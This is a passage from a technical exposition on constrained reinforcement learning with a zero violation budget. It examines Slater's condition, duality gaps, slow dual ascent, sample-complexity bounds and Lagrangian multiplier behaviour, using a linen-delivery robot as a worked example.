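When the curve starts vertically, a small constraint violation can also change the optimal value by much more than the violation itself. *Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* (2023) gives the example of minimising the second coordinate over the unit disc in the plane, subject to the first coordinate being at least 1. Only one point of the disc qualifies, and its second coordinate is 0. The dual function λ − √(1 + λ²) approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. If the constraint is relaxed by ε, the minimum drops by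 √(ε(2 − ε)), which is about 0.045 for ε = 0.001. An algorithm that satisfies the constraint to within 0.001 can therefore return a value whose error is about 45 times the violation. The robot's problem is just as sensitive, since allowing a violation probability of 0.0001 raises the return by 0.02.

### How slowly dual ascent converges

Suppose the robot switches to the best speed for the current multiplier after every update. Once λ has passed 1, dual ascent with step size η becomes

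λ ← λ + η/λ².

The steps shrink as λ grows, so a differential equation approximates them well. It is dλ/dk = η/λ², where k counts the updates, and its solution is λ³/3 = ηk plus a constant. Hence

λ ≈ (3ηk)^(1/3).

With η = 1 and a million updates, λ is about 144, the violation probability is about 0.00005 and the return is about 8.014. The policy converges to the safe crawl, but cutting the violation probability tenfold takes about 32 times as many updates. Increasing the step size helps little, because an eightfold increase only doubles λ.

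Since each update adds η times the current violation probability, λ/η also approximates the sum of all violation probabilities so far. If the robot makes one run per update, the expected number of violations is about 144 in the first million runs, and it grows without limit as the runs continue. In the problem with two routes, once the multiplier has passed the threshold, exact dual ascent stops raising it.

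Many convergence guarantees depend on the distance to an optimal multiplier. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues show that dual ascent needs at most

(λ₀ − λ*)² / (2ηε)

updates to come within ε of a neighbourhood of the optimum, where λ₀ is the starting value and λ* an optimal multiplier. (The neighbourhood's size depends on the step size and on how well the agent solves each inner problem.) Halving ε doubles this bound. In the speed problem there is no λ* to put into the formula. Bringing g(λ) within ε of 8 requires λ = 1/ε, which takes about 1/(3ηε³) updates, so halving ε multiplies the work by eight. *Parametrization and convergence of a primal-dual block-coordinate approach to linearly-constrained nonsmooth optimization* (2024) finds a similar loss for a different primal-dual method, whose proven convergence rates are slower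 if no optimal multiplier exists.

*Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (2020) replaces Slater's condition with a weaker assumption, that the set of optimal multipliers is nonempty and bounded. A zero budget violates this assumption too. The set is unbounded in the two-route example, where it contains every number from 200 upward, and empty in the adjustable-speed example.

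### Policies that cannot reach zero risk

Sometimes the environment has a safe policy but the learner cannot represent it. A softmax policy, the usual choice for neural networks with discrete actions, gives each action a probability proportional to e^θ, where θ is the network's score for that action. An exponential is never zero, so every action, including unsafe ones, keeps a positive probability.

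In the earlier example of the robot with two routes, a softmax policy takes the shortcut with probability x and violates the constraint with probability 0.01x. The violation probability can be arbitrarily small but never zero, so no softmax policy meets a zero budget. The dual function is still max{8, 10 − 0.01λ}, although above λ = 200 the policies only approach the score of 8. Every multiplier from 200 upward still minimises this function, so the dual optimum exists even though the constrained problem has no feasible policy.

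During training, the shortcut's score drifts towards minus infinity. At a fixed λ = 250, each unit of shortcut probability x lowers the Lagrangian by 0.5. The gradient with respect to the difference between the two scores is −0.5x(1 − x), which approaches zero as x does. With a step size of 1, x falls roughly as 2/k, where k is the number of updates. After 1,000 updates, x is about 0.002 and the violation probability is about 0.00002. The remaining risk is an artefact of the policy class. If the robot always takes the most probable route after training, it takes the safe one and the risk is exactly zero.

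Paternain and colleagues test dual ascent with a softmax policy in a small grid where an agent can reach its goal over a safe bridge or take a shorter path over an unsafe one. When they require the agent to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability, it learns to take the safe one. No softmax policy could have met a requirement of 100 per cent.

Fixed exploration noise is a worse problem, because it keeps the risk from falling below a positive minimum. Suppose the robot picks one of its two routes at random in a tenth of its runs. It then takes the shortcut in at least 5 per cent of runs, whatever it has learned, and its violation probability is at least 0.05 · 0.01 = 0.0005. The zero budget is therefore infeasible, with a safety margin of −0.0005. Above λ = 200 the dual function is 8.1 − 0.0005λ, which falls without limit as λ grows.

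With η = 1, once the multiplier passes the threshold, dual ascent keeps adding 0.0005 to it per update, or 500 per million updates, indefinitely. These increases don't change the robot's behavior, because it already takes the safe route whenever it has a choice. *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming* (2021) proves that another primal-dual method behaves similarly. If a linear program has no feasible point, the method's dual variables diverge, changing by nearly the same amount at each iteration, and the direction of this drift certifies infeasibility.

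The growth of the multiplier can therefore help diagnose the problem. Under fixed noise, doubling a long training run roughly doubles the multiplier, whereas in the speed problem it raises the multiplier by only about 26 per cent. More training eventually helps in the speed problem, but under fixed noise the designer has to change the problem, for example by reducing the noise to zero over time or by applying the constraint to the policy without the noise.

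### Where the general duality theorem uses Slater's condition

Paternain and colleagues allow continuous states and actions and let the policy depend on the state in any way. They prove that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. This is surprising because the return is not a concave function of the policy.

The proof uses the perturbation function, which for a single constraint gives the best return at each budget. Paternain and colleagues first show that this function is concave by averaging occupancy measures, as in a finite problem. They then apply a standard result, which they call Fenchel–Moreau, that a concave perturbation function and Slater's condition together imply strong duality.

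Concavity alone does not guarantee a zero duality gap at the edge of the feasible range, because the curve can jump there. The dual value D* is the limit of the curve as the budget falls to the edge, while P* is the curve's value at the edge. If the curve starts vertically but does not jump, D* equals P* but no finite multiplier is optimal. A jump makes D* and P* differ, which creates a duality gap.

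TTIC gives an example of a convex problem whose optimal value jumps when the constraint is relaxed. The problem is to minimise e^(−x) subject to x²/y ≤ 0, with y > 0. Every feasible point has x = 0, so the optimum is 1. If any violation is allowed, however small, x can be arbitrarily large as long as y is large enough to keep x²/y within the limit. The infimum therefore drops to 0. The dual value is also 0.

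A small change to the speed problem produces such a jump in a constrained MDP. Suppose the robot misses a lift at the slowest crawl, v = 0, but catches it at any higher speed, which adds 1 to its return. Its return is then 8 at v = 0 and 9 + 2v at every higher speed. The only safe policy has a return of 8, but for λ ≥ 1 the dual function is 9 + 1/λ, so D* = 9 and the gap is 1. The rewards are bounded and the zero budget is feasible, so Slater's condition is the only assumption of the theorem that fails, and the theorem would be false without it.

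This gap depends on the sudden change in reward at v = 0. If rewards, costs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and action, and the set of occupancy measures is compact, the curve cannot jump. As the budget shrinks to zero, compactness ensures that a subsequence of the best policies' occupancy measures converges to the occupancy measure of some policy. By continuity, that policy has zero cost and earns the limiting return, so P* is at least D*. *Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* also rules out a gap without Slater's condition, for convex problems over bounded sets, using Sion's theorem, a general result on swapping a minimum and a maximum.

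Wei and Chen (2014), in *Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes with Finite-horizon Expected Total Cost Criteria*, study continuous-time models with countably many states. They prove that the set of occupancy measures is compact and show, without assuming Slater's condition, that an optimal policy exists. They add the condition for their duality theorem, which establishes that the duality gap is zero and that an optimal dual solution exists. Since their costs are continuous in the action, the compactness argument should give the zero gap without Slater's condition, which seems to be needed only for the optimal dual solution.

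A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* objected to its assumption of Slater's condition. The condition is usually defined for convex problems, where it already implies a zero duality gap, so the theorem appeared to assume its conclusion. But the convex result does not apply directly to policies, and the concavity of the perturbation function supplies the missing step. After the rebuttal, the reviewer agreed that the result was non-trivial but called the assumption "still strong". The reviewer had also asked which reward functions satisfy the assumption, and none do when the budget is zero and costs are nonnegative.

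A second theorem in the same paper extends the result to neural networks and other policies with finitely many parameters. If the network can approximate every policy to within an error ε, the dual value falls short of P* by at most

(B₀ + λ_ε B) ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ and B bound the reward and the cost per step. The multiplier λ_ε belongs to a tighter problem, in which the budget is lower by Bε/(1 − γ). With a zero budget, the tighter problem demands a negative expected cost, which no policy can achieve. Paternain and colleagues remark that λ_ε is then infinite. The bound still holds, but it no longer limits the shortfall, however accurate the network is.

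### A duality gap caused by model uncertainty

In a robust constrained MDP, the designer knows only a range for the transition probabilities and wants a policy that performs well in the worst case within that range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a problem can have a duality gap even with a safety margin.

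The example has two states, here called "home" and "away". The agent starts at home and earns 1 for each step there. Each step away earns 1 unit of a second reward, whose discounted total must reach a level ρ. At home the agent can stay or try to leave, and it always returns after one step away. An attempt to leave succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The discount factor is 0.5.

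Let x be the probability that the agent tries to leave when it is at home. The worst case for the main reward is that attempts often succeed, and the worst case for the second reward is that they rarely do. The two worst-case totals are

1/(0.5 + 0.1875x) and 0.125x/(0.5 + 0.0625x).

Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with ρ = 1, which no policy can meet because the second total never exceeds 2/9. Their formulas do yield a gap at ρ = 0.1. Slater's condition holds there, since an agent that always tries to leave reaches 0.222, above the required 0.1. The best feasible policy tries to leave with probability 0.42 and earns about 1.727. The dual function has its minimum of about 1.755 at λ ≈ 2.45, so the gap is about 0.027.

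The gap arises because the two totals assume different environments, so averaging occupancy measures no longer makes the perturbation function concave. The curve of best return against ρ lies below the straight line between "never leave" and "always try to leave", and the dual value lies on that line.

The gap closes if the agent chooses randomly between these two behaviours before the run starts. If it has a 0.45 probability of choosing to try to leave at every opportunity, and otherwise never tries, its worst-case totals average 0.1 and 1.755. Ma and colleagues point out that an earlier proof of strong duality for robust problems relied on this kind of initial randomization, which changes the set of allowed policies. They also caution that a duality gap does not rule out convergence of a primal-dual algorithm.

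The table compares the examples. All have a budget of zero except the last, which requires a minimum amount of a second reward.

| Problem | Feasible? | Duality gap | Does a finite multiplier attain the dual optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes, any policy | Yes, without a margin | None | Yes, every multiplier from 200 upward |
| Adjustable speed | Yes, without a margin | None | No |
| Adjustable speed with the lift | Yes, without a margin | 1 | No |
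| Two routes, softmax policy | No, but the risk can approach zero | No constrained optimum to compare | Yes, every multiplier from 200 upward |
| Two routes, fixed exploration noise | No, the risk is at least 0.0005 | No constrained optimum to compare | No, the dual function falls without limit |
| Uncertain transitions, ρ = 0.1 | Yes, with a margin | About 0.027 | Yes, about 2.45 |

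## Learning guarantees as the safety margin shrinks to zero

In the robot's two-route problem, any multiplier above 200 gives the right policy, but a learning algorithm doesn't initially know the returns and violation probabilities needed to calculate that threshold. Most convergence proofs instead use the safety margin ξ to compute an upper limit for the multiplier. The error bounds depend on this limit, so they grow as ξ shrinks and are uninformative at ξ = 0.

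### How the margin enters a convergence proof

*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a typical primal-dual algorithm, which updates the policy and the multiplier in turn. Each iteration raises the probability of actions that do well under the current Lagrangian and lowers that of the others. It then takes one step of dual ascent and projects the multiplier onto a fixed interval, so that a value above the upper end is reset to that end.

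Slater's condition bounds the optimal multiplier by λ* ≤ (P* − J_R(π′))/ξ, where π′ is a policy whose cost is at least ξ below the budget. The length of the interval comes from this bound.

P* and J_R(π′) are unknown, so the algorithm must use the full range of possible returns as an upper bound on their difference. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, this range is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. With a margin of 0.001, the resulting bound allows multipliers up to 10,000, although the robot's true threshold is 200. Ding and colleagues double the limit, so their interval would extend to 20,000.

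A penalty of C ≥ 2λ* per unit of violation limits how far a near-optimal policy for the penalised objective can exceed the budget. A policy π that exceeds the budget by v can earn at most λ*v more than P*, the best return within the budget, because the curve of best returns against budget never rises above a line of slope λ* through P*. The penalty Cv is at least twice that gain, so the penalised shortfall P* − J_R(π) + Cv is at least Cv/2. If the shortfall is at most δ, then v ≤ 2δ/C.

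After T iterations, the two guarantees are

average shortfall in return ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)²√T),

average violation ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)²√T).

Only the violation bound depends on the margin. The penalised shortfall contains the squared distance from the starting multiplier, zero, to the end of the interval, which grows as 1/ξ². Dividing by C, which grows as 1/ξ, leaves one factor of 1/ξ. At γ = 0.9, about 5 billion iterations guarantee a shortfall in return of at most 0.01. With ξ = 0.001, guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.01 takes about 400 trillion iterations, and a margin ten times smaller takes 100 times as many. These are worst-case figures, and the algorithm may do far better on a particular problem.

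Ding and colleagues call Slater's condition mild because a designer usually knows some strictly feasible policy. With a zero budget and nonnegative costs, no policy is strictly feasible. But their proof uses the margin only to find a number that is at least 2λ*, and in a finite problem such a number exists even at a zero budget. A designer who had other grounds for believing that λ* is at most 200 could cap the multiplier at 400, and the same argument would bound the violation without a margin. The main term of the bound is proportional to the cap, so a cap of 400 instead of 20,000 would cut the required number of iterations by a factor of 2,500. However, the designer has no general way to choose the cap at a zero budget.

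### Approximate and strict feasibility

Other results concern how many samples a learner needs to meet one of two goals. Under approximate (or "relaxed") feasibility, the final policy must come within ε of the optimal return and may exceed the budget by up to ε. Strict feasibility has the same return requirement but doesn't allow the policy to exceed the budget at all.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies a learner that can gather data only by running episodes from the start. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the paper's algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for approximate feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) for strict feasibility, ignoring logarithmic factors.

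The margin disappears from the first figure because the algorithm loosens the budget by ε/2, which gives the safest policy a margin of at least ε/2 regardless of the original problem. Liu and colleagues formally assume a positive budget, but this step would also work with a budget of zero. The learner gets a policy that may break the rule with probability ε.

For strict feasibility, the algorithm tightens the budget by Δ so that estimation errors do not push the final policy over the original limit. This lowers the achievable return. One way to meet the tighter budget is to follow the safest policy in a share Δ/ξ of episodes, which reduces the return by at most HΔ/ξ. Keeping this bound within ε/2 requires Δ to be at most ξε/(2H). The learner must then estimate costs to within roughly Δ, and the number of samples needed grows as 1/Δ². Substituting Δ for ε in SAH³/ε² gives the rate for strict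 feasibility, up to a constant factor. With H = 10 and ξ = 0.001, strict feasibility takes about 100 million times as many episodes as approximate feasibility. At ξ = 0, the permitted tightening is zero and the formula diverges.

The same dependence on the margin appears in two other settings, both with a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state and action. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) covers long-run averages. Its rates contain B, a bound on the expected time before the process settles into the states it keeps revisiting, and W, a bound on how much the starting state can affect accumulated reward or cost. The multiplier's cap is 18/ε for approximate feasibility and 8/ξ for strict feasibility, so in the approximate case it depends on the permitted error ε instead of the margin ξ. *Sample Complexity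 Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) allows very many states but assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in m known features.

| Setting | Approximate feasibility | Strict feasibility | Is 1/ξ² unavoidable in the strict case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, no simulator | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) | Yes, by a matching lower bound |
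| Long-run average, simulator | SA(B + W)/ε² | SA(B + W)/(ε²ξ²) | Yes, by lower bounds |
| Linear features, simulator | m²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | m²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ξ²) | Conjectured |

All the rates in the table are upper bounds, meaning numbers of samples that suffice for a particular algorithm. A lower bound is a number of samples that every algorithm needs on the hardest problems of a given kind. For episodes without a simulator, the strict lower bound carries over from a 2022 result by Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári for discounted problems with a simulator, because a simulator can be used to generate ordinary episodes. Wei and colleagues prove their own lower bounds, SAW/(ε²ξ²) for any sampling scheme and SAB/(ε²ξ²) for schemes that sample every state-action pair equally often. Shrinking the margin tenfold therefore multiplies the number of samples any algorithm needs in the worst case by 100.

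When the budget is exactly zero, no number of samples is enough to guarantee strict feasibility in general. Suppose the robot's shortcut is safe in one building but leads to a breach once in a million runs in another. After 1,000 trips on the shortcut in the second building, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the robot has had no breach, in which case its data look the same as in the first. A learner that gets close to the optimal return in the first building must usually take the shortcut, so it will usually take it in the second too and break the rule. No fixed number of runs solves this, because the breach could always be rarer.

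### "Zero violation" of a budget that is not zero

Several papers guarantee "zero constraint violation", meaning that a policy's expected cost does not exceed its budget, though that cost may still be positive.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) requires the discounted average of a signal g, which ranges from −1 to 1, to be at least 0. Written in terms of the nonnegative cost c = (1 − g)/2, this constraint allows an average cost of up to one half, so its zero threshold is not a zero cost budget. A policy can satisfy the constraint with plenty of room, and the algorithm takes a Slater parameter as an input.

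The method is again to tighten the constraint. Bai and colleagues replace the requirement "at least 0" with "at least κ" for a small κ > 0, and choose κ large enough to absorb the algorithm's remaining error. This gives a return within ε of the optimum and no violation after about 1/ε² samples, where the best earlier result needed 1/ε⁵. Ding and colleagues get zero violation the same way if ε is less than half the margin.

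With a budget of 0.001, the robot could aim for a violation probability of 0.0008 and keep 0.0002 in reserve. Tightening a budget of zero by the same amount would require a violation probability of −0.0002, so the tightened problem has no solution. Dual ascent would then raise the multiplier forever, even if the robot never left the safe route.

A stricter version of the goal is to stay within the budget in every episode, including those that the learner uses to explore. Here the usual measure of performance is regret, the total return lost over T episodes compared with the best policy that meets the constraint. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, assume that the learner starts with a known safe policy of margin ξ₀, which may be smaller than the largest achievable margin ξ. Their algorithm first searches for a policy with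 a margin of at least ξ/2 and then explores from there. Its regret is of order

√T/ξ + 1/(ξ₀ξ),

and they prove a lower bound of the same order for every algorithm that stays within budget throughout. A learner that starts without a safe policy has to break the constraint while it searches for one. In their comparison of earlier methods, the bound on the total violation in that case is 1/ξ⁴, which is only an upper bound but grows 10,000-fold when the margin shrinks tenfold.

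The rule for safe exploration shows what happens at a zero budget. Let β < d be a bound on the known policy's cost, and let w be a cautious estimate of the new policy's cost, with w > d. The learner then follows the known policy with probability

(w − d)/(w − β)

and tries the new one in the remaining episodes. For d = 0.001, β = 0 and w = 0.05, it tries the new policy in 2 per cent of episodes. If d is also 0, the formula gives a probability of 1 for every positive w. The learner never tries anything new, so it gathers no data that could bring w down.

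### Learning without a multiplier

Algorithms can do without Slater's condition if they accept some violations during learning. *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (Wei, Yu and Neely, 2019) gives an early result of this kind, for convex optimisation rather than reinforcement learning. It bounds both regret and total violation at order √T, assuming only that the set of optimal multipliers is nonempty and bounded. Many problems with equality constraints satisfy this assumption, but the robot's zero budget does not, even when written as the equality J_C(π) = 0.

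Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, drop the multiplier altogether. Their algorithm, Weighted Constrained Optimistic Policy Search (WC-OPS), works directly with occupancy measures. The problem must be finite, with a fixed number of steps per episode. Rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, while costs come from a fixed but unknown distribution. The budget is zero, and costs may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, which includes the robot's cost of 0 or 1. Each episode goes as follows:

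1. Run the policy that belongs to the current occupancy measure, and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the loss (one minus the reward) of each visited state-action pair, dividing by an upper bound on the chance of visiting it, plus a small constant. Pairs that the policy rarely visits thus get a larger weight when they do occur.
3. Update the average observed cost of each pair and the set of transition probabilities that are still plausible given the data.
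4. Subtract from each average cost a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to that pair.
5. Collect all occupancy measures that are possible under some plausible transition probabilities and whose total cost, after subtracting the bonuses, is at most zero.
6. Choose from this set the occupancy measure that best balances a low estimated loss against closeness to the previous one.

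The word "weighted" refers to a safeguard for constraints that change over time. If the accumulated cost exceeds a limit that grows as √t, where t is the number of episodes so far, the algorithm gives recent costs more weight in its estimates. With a fixed cost distribution, the accumulated cost almost never exceeds this limit, so the estimates remain plain averages.

The set in step 5 is optimistic because it includes every policy that the data have not ruled out as unsafe. With high probability, it contains every truly safe policy, so if the problem is feasible, the algorithm has a policy to choose even when the truly safe policies have no margin. Tightening instead shrinks the feasible set and leaves it empty at a zero budget. The algorithm also has no multiplier that could grow too large, so its analysis does not need a cap.

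The bonuses also limit the violations. The chosen policy's estimated cost is at most the sum of its bonuses, and its true cost exceeds the estimate by at most the same sum, apart from errors in the transition probabilities. Each bonus shrinks as 1/√N, and the sum of 1/√n for n from 1 to T is about 2√T. With L steps per episode, Stradi and colleagues obtain a regret of at most

14 L S² √(2TA ln(TS²A/δ))

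and, for a single constraint, a total positive violation of at most

18 L S √(2TA ln(2TSA/δ)),

where δ sets the probability that the bounds fail. Neither contains the margin. An earlier primal-dual algorithm from the same group guaranteed only the smaller of √T/ξ² and T^(3/4), which at a zero margin leaves T^(3/4). For T = 100 million, that is a million, compared with 10,000 for √T.

Positive violation adds up only the amounts by which episodes exceed the budget, so a very cautious episode cannot make up for an earlier unsafe one. Bounding it is generally a stronger guarantee than bounding a total that allows such offsets. For the robot, the two measures are the same because no episode can have a negative cost, and both equal the expected number of breaches.

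A version of the result for costs that change arbitrarily keeps the √T bound on violation, but it compares the return only with a fraction ξ/(1 + ξ) of the unconstrained optimum, where ξ is defined slightly more strictly. When the margin is zero, this fraction is also zero, so the result gives no meaningful guarantee about return.

Stradi and colleagues compared WC-OPS with two algorithms from 2020 on several small synthetic problems, running it about ten times on each: OptCMDP, which solves an optimistic linear program in every episode and already had √T bounds without Slater's condition, and OptPrimalDual-CMDP, which uses multipliers and has bounds that grow as 1/ξ. With random rewards and costs, WC-OPS had about the same regret as OptCMDP and less than OptPrimalDual-CMDP. Its violation was clearly lower than both in one experiment and similar in another. When the rewards changed arbitrarily,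 it had less regret than OptCMDP and similar violation. Stradi and colleagues do not describe any of these problems as lacking a strictly feasible policy, so the support for WC-OPS at a zero margin comes from the proof.

### What a √T bound allows

A total violation of order √T is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode goes to zero. If the robot's expected number of breaches were exactly √T, it would be 100 after 10,000 runs and 1,000 after a million. The average rate would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, but the count would keep growing. The bound does not guarantee that breaches ever stop or that the final policy has no risk. Picking one of the T policies at random gives an expected violation probability of 1/√T, which is never zero.

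The constants matter too. For a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode, with δ = 0.01, the bound on positive violation falls below one breach per episode only after about 86 million episodes. Before that it guarantees nothing, since an episode cannot contain more than one breach.

Because WC-OPS is optimistic, it can treat the robot's shortcut as having zero cost until the shortcut's bonus drops to about 0.01, its true cost. With a logarithmic factor of 25, this takes 2 · 25/0.01² = 500,000 trips, during which the robot would break the rule about 5,000 times.

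Much of this is avoidable, because WC-OPS estimates average costs even when the budget is exactly zero and a single breach proves that the action behind it is unsafe. If a learner never repeats an action that has led to a breach, or to a state where it has ruled out every action, each breach rules out at least one more state-action pair. The robot, with 150 product states and four actions, could then break the rule at most 600 times, however long it runs. It would stop taking the shortcut after the first breach there.

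## Gradient-updated multipliers when the limit is zero and violations are rare

A learner can keep a list of forbidden actions in a building with 150 product states, but not in a task with camera images or continuous motion. There, practitioners usually train a neural network policy and adjust one multiplier by dual ascent. At a budget of zero the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η · measured cost).

Each update can only raise λ or leave it unchanged. The earlier calculations with this rule used exact expected costs, but in practice a learner estimates the cost from a batch of runs. If violations are rare, most batches contain none.

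### How long the multiplier takes to reach its threshold

Suppose the robot takes the shortcut in every run and updates λ after each batch of 20 runs. The chance that a batch contains no violation is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, and λ then does not change. A batch with one violation has a violation rate of 1/20 = 0.05, which raises λ by 0.0025 when the step size η is 0.05. On average λ rises by 0.05 · 0.01 = 0.0005 per update, so it needs about 400,000 updates to reach the threshold of 200. By then the robot has made 8 million runs and broken the rule about 80,000 times.

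Rarer violations raise the threshold and also slow the climb towards it. If a route earns Δ more than the safe one and breaks the rule with probability p, the threshold is Δ/p and the average rise per update is ηp. The number of updates is therefore

Δ / (ηp²).

If people jostled the robot in 1 run in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, it would need 4 billion updates and would break the rule 8 million times during them, because each violation still adds only 0.0025 and the threshold is 100 times higher.

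Training runs are usually much shorter than this. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, list the settings of several common algorithms. One is PPO-Lagrangian, which combines a gradient-updated multiplier with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in each update. Its multiplier has a step size of 0.035, and training lasts 150 or 500 rounds of data collection, depending on the task. With one multiplier update per round, 500 rounds on the robot's shortcut would raise λ by about 0.18. Even if λ rose by the full 0.035 every time, it would only reach 17.5. (Simsir and colleagues use these settings with a budget of 25 and much more frequent costs.)

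With a larger step size, λ reaches the threshold in fewer updates. At η = 50, a single violation in a batch raises λ by 2.5, and λ reaches the threshold after about 400 updates and 80 violations. But a large step size is risky early in training, when the robot may enter the ward far more often. If it does so in half of its runs, λ rises by 25 per update and reaches 2,500 after 100 updates, and it can never decrease because the budget is zero.

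A high multiplier also changes how the policy learns. Many implementations divide the Lagrangian by 1 + λ, so that policy updates do not grow with the multiplier. The policy then maximises

(J_R − λJ_C) / (1 + λ).

The reward's weight is 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent, at λ = 200 and 0.04 per cent at λ = 2,500. The agent must then learn to wash, navigate and deliver linen from a reward signal that random error in the cost estimates can easily obscure.

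Rare violations also make the policy's own updates uneven. At λ = 200 the two routes tie on average, but the shortcut looks better by 2/201, or about 0.01, in the 82 per cent of batches without a violation, and worse by about 0.04 in a batch with one violation. An algorithm that limits the size of each policy update, as PPO does, may shrink the rare large corrections more than the frequent small ones. The robot would then still drift towards the shortcut at λ = 200, and keeping it off would require a higher multiplier. This effect of limiting updates is a conjecture, and none of the experiments below isolates it.

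### Divergence, freezing and oscillation

λ diverges if the measured cost never reaches zero. If early violations push λ far above the threshold, it stays at an excessive value. The policy can also oscillate between safe and unsafe behaviour, although λ never falls. Explanations below that cite no paper's measurement are deductions from the update rules.

Fixed exploration noise makes λ diverge even after the robot has learned the safe route. Divergence is more dangerous when it comes from a faulty cost critic, the network that predicts future cost. Suppose the critic predicts zero cost for the shortcut because it was trained mostly on runs without violations. The policy is penalized by λ times the predicted cost, so the penalty stays at zero however large λ grows. Real violations keep raising λ, but the robot keeps taking the shortcut. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*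 (2026) gives a one-step problem of this kind, in which the multiplier diverges and the policy stays unsafe because its cost estimates provide no direction that reduces cost.

The same paper proves that if the multiplier grows more slowly than linearly, the long-run average of the measured cost meets the limit. At a zero budget this follows directly, because λ equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all measured costs. The paper notes that this result does not bound the number of violating episodes. Linear growth signals a problem, but it looks the same whether exploration noise or a blind critic causes it. To tell the two causes apart, a designer can switch off exploration and check which route the robot takes.

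When the limit is zero, the multiplier λ freezes once violations stop, because a policy with no violations doesn't lower it. Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks usually allow a cost of 25 per episode. At that limit, the same policy lowers λ by 25η per update, where η is the multiplier's learning rate, so a multiplier that has overshot comes down quickly. At a limit of zero, it stays too high. This doesn't change the optimal policy, but it makes the learner less likely to find it.

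When λ oscillates, it rises until the policy becomes cautious, falls while the policy stays under its limit, and rises again once violations return. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared PPO-Lagrangian with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) at a cost limit of 25. CPO has no running multiplier and instead solves a small constrained problem at each policy update. The costs of both algorithms oscillated around the limit, but PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training far above or far below it. The swings were larger in navigation tasks with a lot of randomness than in running tasks with a speed limit.

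At a limit of zero the falling half of that cycle is missing, so any oscillation must have another cause.

One possible explanation is delay, because many implementations average the cost over a window of recent batches. A window of ten spreads each violation's effect on λ equally over ten updates. The total increase is the same as without averaging, but most of it comes after the policy has changed. The PPO-Lagrangian settings listed by Simsir and colleagues use a window of 100 rounds, while training in the navigation tasks lasts only 150.

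Another cause is a multiplier that the designer allows to fall. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens if the learner computes the best multiplier for the current policy from scratch. For a policy with average cost c and limit d, this multiplier minimises λ(d − c). Because the expression is linear in λ, the solution is zero while c is within the limit and jumps to the highest permitted value once c exceeds it. If the robot applied this rule to batches of 20 shortcut runs, the multiplier would be zero after 82 per cent of the batches and at its maximum after the rest. The paper smooths the jump with a quadratic term.

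Decay has a gentler but similar effect. Suppose a designer multiplies λ by 1 − κ in every update, so that it cannot stay too high forever. The update then equals

λ + η(measured cost − κλ/η),

which is ordinary dual ascent with a budget of κλ/η. With η = 0.05 and κ = 0.00001, the decay balances the average rise of 0.0005 at λ = 50, so the multiplier never gets near 200 and the robot keeps to the shortcut. With κ = 0.000001, λ can reach 200 but then hovers there, and the robot switches back and forth. Its average violation probability settles at 0.000001 · 200/0.05 = 0.004, which means that it takes the shortcut in 40 per cent of runs. A decay of one part in a million has turned a ban into a budget.

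Finally, the cost critic can forget past violations. Algorithms that learn from stored experience often keep only the latest million transitions. If each episode has 1,000 steps, the store no longer contains a violation after 1,000 safe episodes. PPO discards its data after each round, so its critic can forget much sooner. The predicted cost of the shortcut may then drift towards zero, and the robot may try it again. On average it makes 100 trips before the next violation, and each clean trip reinforces the low prediction. Simsir and colleagues train their safety critic on stored data partly to retain old violations, since violations can become sparse as the policy improves.

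### Caps on the multiplier and floors under the critic

Implementers often cap λ to keep it from growing indefinitely. In the experiments by Simsir and colleagues, the cap was 10 for their own method and 100 for SAC-Lagrangian, a comparison algorithm that adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic. The linen robot's threshold for giving up the shortcut is 200, so with a cap of 100 it would never do so.

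Without a cap, a lasting excess of cost over the budget would push the multiplier up forever. Simsir and colleagues prove a bound on the average cost when the multiplier is capped. The bound grows by every increase in the multiplier that the cap prevents, so the multiplier can stay at its cap while any amount of violation continues.

The same experiments revealed a fault in the cost critic. SAC-Lagrangian chooses actions with a low predicted cost, so it favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The critic then uses these underestimates to update its other predictions, which compounds the error. The true discounted cost had to lie between 0 and 100, but in one run Simsir and colleagues observed a prediction of about −800, and the return collapsed. They now set every negative prediction to zero.

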